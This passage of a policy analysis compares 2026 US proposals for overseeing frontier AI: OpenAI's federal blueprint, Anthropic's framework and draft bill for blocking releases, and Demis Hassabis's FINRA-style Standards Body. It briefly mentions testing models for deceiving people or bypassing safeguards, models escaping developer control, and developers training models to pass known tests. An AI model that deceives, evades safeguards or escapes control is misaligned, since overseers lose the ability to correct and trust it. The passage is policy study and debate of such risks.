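OpenAI does not ask for that order of events. Its blueprint calls for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", and OpenAI (2026) used nearly the same words in its policy agenda of June 3. But "in place" could mean that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI is actually evaluating models, which could be several years apart. The Great American AI Act draft would displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such a period began when the bill passed, CAISI could still be hiring for much of it.

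How much the public would lose before CAISI begins its evaluations depends on the bill. The states have no equivalent test to lose if CAISI starts late. Congress could also make the copied duties, such as published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection, take effect at once. Khan considers both fairly easy to legislate because legislative models already exist. The larger loss would be the states' ability to add protections while CAISI was being built. Congress could avoid most of that loss by starting preemption only after CAISI had completed its first compulsory evaluations. OpenAI's text neither includes nor rules out this condition.

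### OpenAI's position after June

In July Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and said that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. By September he was more willing to let states go ahead. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks and another to set independence rules for AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI still preferred federal assessments, but that recent jumps in capability had led it to support some bills it had not backed before. The auditor bill partly addresses Khan's objection about independence.

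Lehane also urged Congress to pass compulsory safety rules before it adjourned, and promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support", an effort that became part of the SAFA plan. On September 15 he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal requirement of third-party review. The blueprint had already asked for annual audits in June, so only the support for a bill was new. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported the same day that the industry's warnings faced political intransigence in Washington.

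Critics suspected OpenAI of self-interest. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) argued that large developers already did everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would mainly burden smaller ones. The article lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane's post describes them as OpenAI's internal rule for its Astra model. Lehane wanted the law to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. That would answer the criticism if Congress set the threshold high enough, although a startup would still bear the full burden of compliance once it reached the frontier.

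OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against state AI rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts that spending with Lehane's talk of reverse federalism. The two are not strictly inconsistent, because the money is Brockman's own and OpenAI did endorse the California bills. Still, the spending gives state legislators a reason to ask how long the company's support for state laws would last once Congress offered preemption.

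OpenAI moved only partway toward supporting a power to block. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". A week later, Lehane went further than anything in the June text, writing that governments should set shared safety bars for when development should "slow or stop". He did not say who would enforce those bars against a developer that disagreed, or propose giving CAISI that power.

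## Anthropic's framework and draft bill: a power to block, and evaluators paid by developers

Anthropic wants the government to have the legal power to stop a release, which OpenAI's blueprint leaves out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10, two days before Commerce forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He argues that frontier models should undergo technical testing and auditing, as airplanes do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that falls short. Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay as its Advanced AI Framework. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model in far fewer cases than the framework would.

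### The comparison with aviation

Amodei used to favor lighter regulation. Anthropic backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because, he writes, nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early would create pointless work while missing the real dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's own safety policy, he thinks the least important items on a fixed list of requirements could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort. He now considers the risks definite enough for binding rules because of Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities caused alarm in April. He expects biological risks to follow soon.

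He draws parallels with cars, drugs and above all airplanes, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers design them badly. His model for a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A similar government agency could do the testing, as could private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

The comparison with aviation fits the testing better than it fits the decision to release. An aircraft maker must show that a new airliner is safe before the FAA will certify the design and allow it into service, whereas under Anthropic's framework a developer may release a model unless the government shows a reason to stop it. The FAA can also rely on decades of crash investigations, and AI evaluators have nothing similar. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and would then need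 stricter rules than he now proposes.

### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. A developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial condition exempts most companies. The spending test is meant to cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing yet. Such a laboratory would escape California's heavier duties, which depend on revenue. A startup with $50 million would be exempt under Anthropic's rules even if it found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

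Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up any of the other three. The list is longer than the White House's and shorter than OpenAI's. A short list is useful when the overseer can block releases, because it limits the grounds for doing so. Amodei would confine that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism, so an administration could not lawfully block a model because it disliked the model's answers.

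### Who tests, and who pays the testers

The developer would test its own models first and publish a summary of the results. It would issue a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safeguards, whenever it released a model that was materially more capable in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards. At least every six months, it would publish a risk report on all the models it offers and on any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally.

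Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of whether the developer had understated the risk or redacted too much. The developer could protect its trade secrets but could not otherwise stop the evaluator from publishing criticism, including of how the developer behaved during the review.

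The framework sets no review window. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, so its work follows a six-monthly cycle more than the release of any particular model. Instead, the framework makes it a violation to deny the evaluator "sufficient time and/or access". A developer that allowed three days to review a very capable new model could still release it, but the government could act against the developer afterwards. This avoids setting a number of days that might suit one model and not the next, but nobody knows how much time is enough until an official or a judge decides, perhaps after the model has been released.

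Anthropic's text requires that an evaluator have no "financial interest in the developer", but the developer hires the evaluator, and a large fee is a financial interest in the ordinary sense. Anthropic suggests using government money or a common industry fund so that no evaluator depends on any one developer. It also suggests cooling-off periods before an evaluator's staff take jobs in the industry, and warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. An agency could counter this by rating evaluators on their rigour and assigning the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would help most, because an evaluator could no longer win business by being lenient. But Anthropic offers most of these measures as possibilities for policymakers to explore, and a legislator could adopt the framework without them.

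### When the government could block or reverse a release

Amodei's essay is firm that the government should have this power. The framework is more tentative and sets out options that legislators can "mix and match". Under the main option, an agency would look for four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
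- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, or forbid it to deploy further covered models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic's summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes the power as authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. A law that provided only for fines would arguably fit that description, because fines can deter.

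Anthropic adds several optional limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue for each remedy instead of imposing it, and developers could challenge remedies in a fast judicial review. The agency might also be unable to act on its own view of the risk. Under that limit, if government testers found a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed, the agency could act only if it could also fault the evaluator's qualifications, time or access.

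The word "imminent" appears in only one place among these options. If the agency had to go to court, the law could fast-track the lawsuit in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, or allow a provisional order in those cases that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could still act when a risk wasn't imminent, but less quickly.

### From registration to a court order under the draft bill

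Politico published the draft on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The framework leaves the choice of agency open, but the draft gives the job to the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a critical article in Transformer, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

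1. An evaluator registers with Commerce. It certifies its own fitness for the work, because the draft contains no licensing system and no standards for evaluators.
2. A developer has the evaluator check its models and may pay for the work, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.
3. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk, it must report it to Commerce within 72 hours.
4. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it petitions a federal court. It has to make its own detailed case that the model is dangerous, separate from anything the evaluator has written.
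5. A judge in Washington, DC, decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The court could block the model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) report the same test. According to Stanciuc, the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in the framework, is not on that list, but Hashim says other provisions in the draft deal with it.

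The payment rule would stop a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report or withholding the fee after a bad one, but it would not protect the evaluator's next contract. An evaluator that published a damning review would keep its $2 million fee, yet the developer could hire someone else the next year, and other evaluators would notice. Critics usually make the same complaint about auditors paid by the firms they audit. Random assignment or pooled funding would have addressed the problem, but the draft lets the developer pay the evaluator directly. Self-certification is also much weaker than the oversight proposed in Amodei's essay, in which the government would authorise and inspect any private evaluators.

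The 72-hour rule would require the evaluator to tell Commerce about an emergency, but none of the reported terms would make the developer wait while Commerce decided what to do. If an evaluator found an imminent danger on a Monday, the developer could launch on Wednesday, and the evaluator could still meet its deadline by reporting on Thursday. Commerce would then have to assemble its own evidence before a judge could act. A law is needed for careless developers, since most developers would probably delay a launch after such a finding, if only because of the lawsuits that could follow.

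### A serious risk that is not imminent

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model using 5 × 10^25 operations and plans to release it on May 1. In April, its evaluator finds that a trained biologist who got past the safeguards could use the model to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. The evaluator estimates that the biologist would still need about a year of laboratory work. It knows of nobody who is trying, but a successful attack could kill thousands.

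Under the framework, the evaluator publishes this finding. The agency only has to check whether the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards, without assessing the biology itself. The evaluation did find such a risk, so the agency can seek a remedy. However, the violation concerns models "as deployed", and the prohibition on deployment applies to "further" models. Read literally, this lets the agency act against the new model only after May 1, by treating it as an extreme case and having the developer restrict it. Amodei's essay supports a broader reading, since he wants releases blocked as well as reversed. If legislators also chose to make the agency sue, the case would proceed at the normal speed of litigation, because a danger a year away would not qualify for the emergency procedure. The government could eventually win, but the model might be on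 sale for many months before then.

Under the draft bill, the evaluator's 72-hour duty does not arise, because the risk is not imminent. If Commerce learns of the finding anyway and petitions the court, it can satisfy most of the test, since the harm is foreseeable, comes from a biological weapon and far exceeds 50 deaths. Commerce would still have to persuade a judge that the danger is imminent, even though there is no known attacker and an attack would take a year to prepare. It could argue that the model's help is available to anyone from the first day and that each day of access raises the chance of an attack. A judge might accept this, but Commerce would probably lose on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and the developer could continue to sell the model.

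The risk might become imminent later, for instance if investigators discovered a group buying laboratory equipment. An order would then come too late to do much good, because the group could already have saved the instructions the model gave it. If the developer had let people download the model itself, no court could recall the copies.

A reasonable argument for requiring imminence is that predictions about what a model might enable in a year are uncertain, and a government that could act on them could shut down almost any capable model. Anthropic's experience in June gave it reason to fear that. But laws that reserve emergency orders for imminent dangers usually leave officials an ordinary procedure for slower ones. Anthropic's framework did too, but the draft bill made imminence a condition for blocking a model at all.

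### Why critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act

Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, and finds Anthropic's text much weaker. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but only Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. He presents this as inevitable. That may be too strong, since some developers would pay more for an evaluator whose approval customers or insurers trusted, but a developer that wanted an easy review could probably still find one.

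Hashim also argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" for much the same reason. He points out that the bill would require the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it on the market. The instruction mentions harm to the public, and a sensible judge would consider how either decision could harm the public. But a judge who followed the text closely would start with a list of reasons not to block the model.

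The draft would also limit state power more than the FRONTIER Act would. Both bills would preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child-safety laws in place. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reports that no federal agency or official other than Commerce could suspend one either.

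Hashim also objects that, under the bill, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once the state laws were gone. The framework, by contrast, includes a possible role for agency rulemaking as the technology advances. Amodei opens his essay by complaining that Congress can take years to act, which is hard to reconcile with a law that only Congress can update.

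Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to how the administration treated Anthropic, and thinks the company wrote the bill to protect itself. The text gives this some support, since the court petition, the lack of deference and the bar on other agencies would all have helped Anthropic in June. But they would also help any other developer that faced an arbitrary order, so they could be good protections even if Anthropic wrote them for itself.

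### Anthropic's defence

At first Anthropic stood by the text. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and answers a later, longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. He said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices and that it did not include everything Anthropic wants in law.

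Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard to blocking because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He compared the procedure to the emergency powers in occupational safety law, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that even under the workplace law, the Labor Secretary can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

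The comparison also weakens Cimino's case. The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets a court restrain a danger that could cause death or serious harm immediately, or before officials could remove it through the ordinary enforcement procedures, so whether a danger is imminent depends partly on how long those procedures take. Under a similar definition, Commerce would have a much better chance of stopping the virus-planning model, because the draft gives it no ordinary procedure to wait for.

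Mowshowitz would let the government take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. He thinks this already happens, in what he calls a terrible ad hoc form, and he wants a formal version with a quick right of challenge. He also thinks the evaluator a developer chooses might be the government's only source of information from inside the company, which would make it hard for Commerce to build a separate case. The framework's provisional order, which lapses unless a court upholds it, is close to what he wants. It would have given Anthropic a prompt hearing in June without making the government win a lawsuit before it could protect anyone.

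Cimino also said that the draft does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If that is right, Commerce could issue another directive like the one in June without using the new court procedure. Anthropic would then have gained little protection, and the critics' claim that the bill would make blocking harder than it is now would be much weaker at the federal level. If the bar on suspensions does cover export controls, developers would be safe from such directives, and the critics would be right about the federal government as well as the states. The final wording would have to make clear which Anthropic intends.

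Cimino said that Anthropic took the harm thresholds directly from California law. That is true of the numbers, but California uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not require the danger to be imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for requiring disclosure may be too high for allowing a government to step in. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

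### The promised revision and the November principles

Anthropic's clearest promise is to revise the draft bill's wording on preemption. Hashim reports that Cimino called the wording "not precise enough" and said the company would bring it closer to the framework. In the framework, Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress first enacts federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and even then would limit it to the specific functions that Congress takes over. The revised text would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. A large state such as California could then set its own standards for evaluators, which would partly make up for the lack of federal ones. Cimino offered only further discussion on blocking and thresholds.

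No revised bill had appeared by early December. On December 7 Amodei said that he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that the team had gone beyond its intended task. The June framework is therefore a better guide to what Amodei wants, though the draft is still good evidence of what his company's lobbyists were prepared to offer Congress.

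By then Amodei's position went further than both documents. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Cimino said these ideas were too new for the draft. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

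Embedding evaluators in the company would address part of the criticism of the October draft, because an outsider who works there every day is much harder to mislead than one who reads a report twice a year. But embedded evaluators could come to see the developer's staff as colleagues, so it would matter even more who chooses and pays them.

The speed limit would add the fixed period that the framework lacks. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The wait applies to a model's use inside the company, where neither a launch date nor waiting customers would press the evaluators to finish. It would come when a model could first speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

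## Demis Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US Standards Body in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a separate organization modelled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both built their plans around a government agency. Industry would provide most of the money, developers would share models up to 30 days before release, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

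Hassabis was writing in a personal capacity. Google, his employer, had published its official position in June. That paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), proposes a similar body called a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), which would start by checking procedures. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own safety framework, and outside auditors would report confidentially to the FARO once a year. Developers would give the government early access for outside testing, at least until the FARO had its own technical standards. Hassabis, however, wants his proposed body to examine the models themselves from the beginning.

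### How a model would qualify

A model would be "Frontier-class" if it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, and its developer would then be a "Frontier Lab". The Standards Body would choose the benchmarks and update them as models improved. Hassabis does not specify what they would measure. Google is more specific, and would cover models that can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until a test for these capabilities exists, Google would accept the familiar threshold of 10^26 training operations as a placeholder. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued against compute thresholds on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in July (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

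Benchmarks lack the main convenience of a compute threshold, which is that a developer knows in advance whether the threshold applies to it. Hassabis does not say who would run the qualifying tests. If developers ran them privately, the Standards Body would depend on them to report qualifying scores, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could delay the tests.

Updating the thresholds is harder still, because "frontier" can mean the best models of the day or every model above a fixed level of danger. Suppose that in 2027 a model qualifies for review by scoring 70 on a hacking benchmark. By 2029 the leading models score 95, and the Standards Body has raised the threshold to 90. A startup's new model that scores 75 is now exempt, although it is at least as capable of hacking as the model that qualified in 2027. This may be acceptable for hacking, since defenders will have had two years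 to find and fix flaws with similar models, but it is much less acceptable for biological weapons, because vaccines and disease surveillance improve more slowly than software. A fixed threshold would keep the startup's model under review, but it would also cover more small developers every year as training got cheaper. Hassabis wants the benchmarks to "keep pace" with AI capabilities and expects startups and universities to be exempt, which suggests a threshold that rises as the leading models improve.

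### Tests that change, and then go secret

The Standards Body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security matters. It could also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Hassabis would also have it check for good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans.

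He would renew the tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and drop any that no longer suited current models. The Standards Body would at first develop the tests in consultation with developers, and later build its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see. Hiding the tests is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on a test because its training resembled the test. For example, a developer that knows examiners will ask for help with twenty particular toxins could train its model to refuse those requests. The model would then pass even though it might still help with other toxins.

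Keeping the tests secret and changing them would cause more problems once developers were required to pass. A developer could not check beforehand whether its model would pass. Two rivals that submitted models a month apart might face different tests, and if one failed, it would want proof that its test had been no harder. The Standards Body would have to provide that proof without revealing the questions.

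### From voluntary review to a condition of release

In the first stage, developers would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release", a maximum like the one in the White House order six weeks earlier. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Fortune's AI editor Kahn (2026) reported the period as "at least 30 days", which would make it a minimum and a much stronger commitment.

The second stage would begin once the testing had proved "effective and robust". Developers would then need a frontier model to pass before they could deploy it in the US market. This would reverse the default release rule, because a model still under review would presumably have to wait. Hassabis does not discuss this change. The 30 days would then limit how early the Standards Body received a model, but would no longer guarantee the developer an answer by launch day. A statute could set a deadline for the review,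 but Hassabis does not ask for one.

Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they were good enough, but he gives no date and doesn't say who would decide. The Standards Body would have an interest in judging the tests good enough, while developers that expected to fail would have reason to find faults. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one.

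The change would also need Congress, since a private body cannot bar anyone from the US market. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues that only a statute could make membership compulsory and the body's rules binding. Thomas, who proposed a FINRA-style regulator in April, before Google or Hassabis did, thinks a good deal could happen before a law passed. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the resulting standards. Such an arrangement would have suited Hassabis, who wanted the body running by the end of 2026.

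### The slowdown clause

Hassabis writes that if the situation were serious enough, the Standards Body could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is the most far-reaching power in the essay, and he gives it only half a sentence. His reasoning can be inferred from the rest of the essay, which describes developers as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so even one that wanted more time for safety work might not take it. A common body could arrange for all of them to slow down together.

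Hassabis does not say who would judge a slowdown necessary, or whether a developer could refuse. Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, and Thomas says a statute would need to include, among other things, an exception for safety coordination. Pre-release review would be a poor way to enforce a slowdown because it comes after the training and research are done. The Standards Body would need year-round access to the companies' internal work, which the essay does not give it.

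Related proposals soon followed. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. In September, Amodei also called for pacing frontier AI development.

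### What the text leaves open

Hassabis filled in part of the board in an interview on the day of publication. He told Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that most members should be independent, among them winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and that industry, government and open-source developers should also have seats. The essay itself promises only that independent experts and open-source representatives will be included. Much else is missing:

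- It gives no number of seats. One open-source representative on a board of five would have real influence, and one on a board of 25 would have very little.
- Nobody has the job of appointing or removing members. If the developers chose the independent experts, an independent majority would mean less than it seems to.
- Funding would "likely mostly come from industry", with no rule for dividing the bill. Equal shares would weigh on the smallest frontier developer, while shares based on revenue would make the largest one the main funder. Hassabis does not say whether a company could stop paying.
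- The Standards Body has no guaranteed minimum time with a model. The Council on Foreign Relations experts note that even its access is not settled.
- Nothing defines a pass. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might fail outright, or it might pass because its safeguards keep that ability away from ordinary users.
- A developer whose model fails has nobody to appeal to.

In a short essay, Hassabis could reasonably leave the number of seats to others. His failure to define a pass is more serious, because the Standards Body's power depends on how strict the standard is. The compulsory stage would be a formality if the standard were undemanding, and a strict standard would make it the licensing system that the Trump administration says it does not want. Walker acknowledged in the podcast that there is no consensus on what the standard should be.

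Thomas tries to fill several of the gaps. A developer that failed review would appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. Thomas disagrees with Hassabis about the Turing Award winners. Staff would write the technical rules and run the tests, while board members would approve rules and settle disputes, so board members would need judgement and a willingness to confront companies more than scientific distinction. That seems right, although having a few eminent scientists on the board would make it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome result as incompetent.

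### The case for the design

Hassabis argues that nobody knows how the technology will develop, that experts disagree, and that models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. He therefore recommends "cautious optimism", with rules that can tighten as evidence comes in. A body that revises its tests every few months can keep up with the technology better than a statute can, and it can start work before anyone has settled the final rules. He told Axios that the government's sudden action against Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Under his plan, a developer would at least know where to submit a model and roughly what the examiners would look for.

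The body would take industry money because specialists and computing are expensive. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer's pay and does not expect Congress to let civil servants earn that much. Walker made the same argument for market salaries and added that a rule written into law can go unchanged for years while models advance every few months.

These are good reasons for flexible rules and high pay, but weaker reasons for a private body, since Congress could in theory fund an ordinary agency through a levy and exempt it from normal salary limits. Thomas concedes this, but replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator all these features, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations in finance, energy and horse racing.

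FINRA is an awkward model for the pre-release approval that Hassabis wants in the second stage. TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* cites Politico's observation that FINRA has little involvement in approving new investment products. Pre-release approval is closer to what the FAA does with aircraft, so FINRA's structure can serve as a model for the Standards Body, but FINRA has little experience of the body's main task.

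### Praise from rivals

Leaders of several competing AI companies praised Hassabis's plan. Altman called it "thoughtful", and so did Elon Musk, who added that it was a good starting point for discussions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, usually opposes anything like a licensing regime, but Kahn reports that Sacks saw merit in the idea and preferred it to direct government regulation.

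The praise is evidence that the leading companies had accepted outside testing in principle. It is much weaker evidence that they agreed on the details, because Hassabis had left open nearly all the points they might have disputed, including how much each would pay and what would make a model fail. The Information wrote at the time that the praise would not get the industry far. Sacks became less supportive within weeks, and by August he was calling the White House's version of a FINRA-style regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He preferred something like Hollywood's voluntary film ratings.

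Critics outside the companies objected more strongly to who would be in control. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" because of the conflicts of interest, and the independent analyst Carmi Levy called the proposal self-serving. Hassabis's plan goes beyond self-regulation because it includes federal oversight, but how far beyond depends on the supervising agency, and he does not name one or list its powers. The Information reported that the body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later planned together would have no federal oversight.

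### Advantage to incumbents

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Axios pointed out that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder, and that critics feared the rules would entrench the largest companies. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five large developers and notes that competitors, including Cohere, have pushed back against the recent calls for regulation.

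Hassabis answers this objection more directly than any other. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so most startups and university laboratories would never deal with the Standards Body. Any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and he expects the title to carry prestige. A startup that had just reached the frontier might welcome official confirmation that its model was among the best.

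The exemption protects companies that do not yet threaten the leaders. A startup that catches up, which the leaders have most reason to fear, would go through the full process with a fraction of their staff and face early tests they had helped to write. Thomas sees a similar danger in the definition of the frontier, because incumbents would want one that favors them. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency define it, while Hassabis would leave that to the Standards Body. An independent board might make this safe, so it matters a great deal that Hassabis does not explain how its members would be appointed.

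### Open models

Hassabis would apply the same rules to open and closed models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and then run or modify it without the developer's knowledge. This makes safety review before release more important. In his essay, Hassabis expects developers to help fix serious vulnerabilities discovered after release, but the developer of an open model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. He told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities, although he also expected risks from the large companies' closed models.

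Supporters of open models see a different danger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on July 24 that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). He also wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. Hassabis's review would take up to a month in its voluntary stage.

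The essay partly addresses these concerns. Open-source representatives would sit on the board, and most open models would fall below the threshold. Developers could share a finished model for review while they prepared its launch, so a 30-day review need not delay release by 30 days. That works only if the tests go well, and a compulsory pass could hold a model back for longer. TNW adds that nobody has published an analysis comparing the harms of a month's delay with its benefits, so both Zuckerberg's warning and the review's benefits remain untested.

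### Reach over Chinese developers

The rules would cover frontier models "no matter their country of origin". Shortly after Hassabis wrote this, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with frontier-level performance. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why a Chinese developer would submit to an American body, and finds only one motive in the essay, access to the US market. China had recently called for a global AI organisation open to all countries.

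Market access is a strong motive for a company that sells to American customers through its own service, but it has little effect on a developer that gives its model away, because Americans can download the weights without approval. Thomas would therefore put the duty on American businesses that offer the model to others. Cloud companies could host an open foreign model only if it had passed testing, and the government would pay for the tests and keep a register of approved models. A determined individual could still get around this, but Thomas thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

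Testing a foreign company's model also raises a problem of trust on both sides. The Standards Body would work with US security agencies and weapons laboratories, and a Chinese company would have good reason not to hand them an unreleased model. Thomas would bar foreign companies from the board and from voting, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances that sensitive tests require. Google's white paper suggests reciprocity as a way round this, with governments recognising each other's approvals. Hassabis hopes more generally that an American start would lead to shared international standards.

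Kahn points out that none of this would apply to a model that a government built for its own military, because such a model would not need American customers. This gap would also weaken the slowdown clause, since American developers would be reluctant to slow down while a foreign state programme continued. Hassabis describes the race as geopolitical as well as commercial.

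## From a federal regulator to the companies' own standards authority

On July 17, three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body, an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body on the same model, but it would not report to any government agency.

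### A regulator under the SEC

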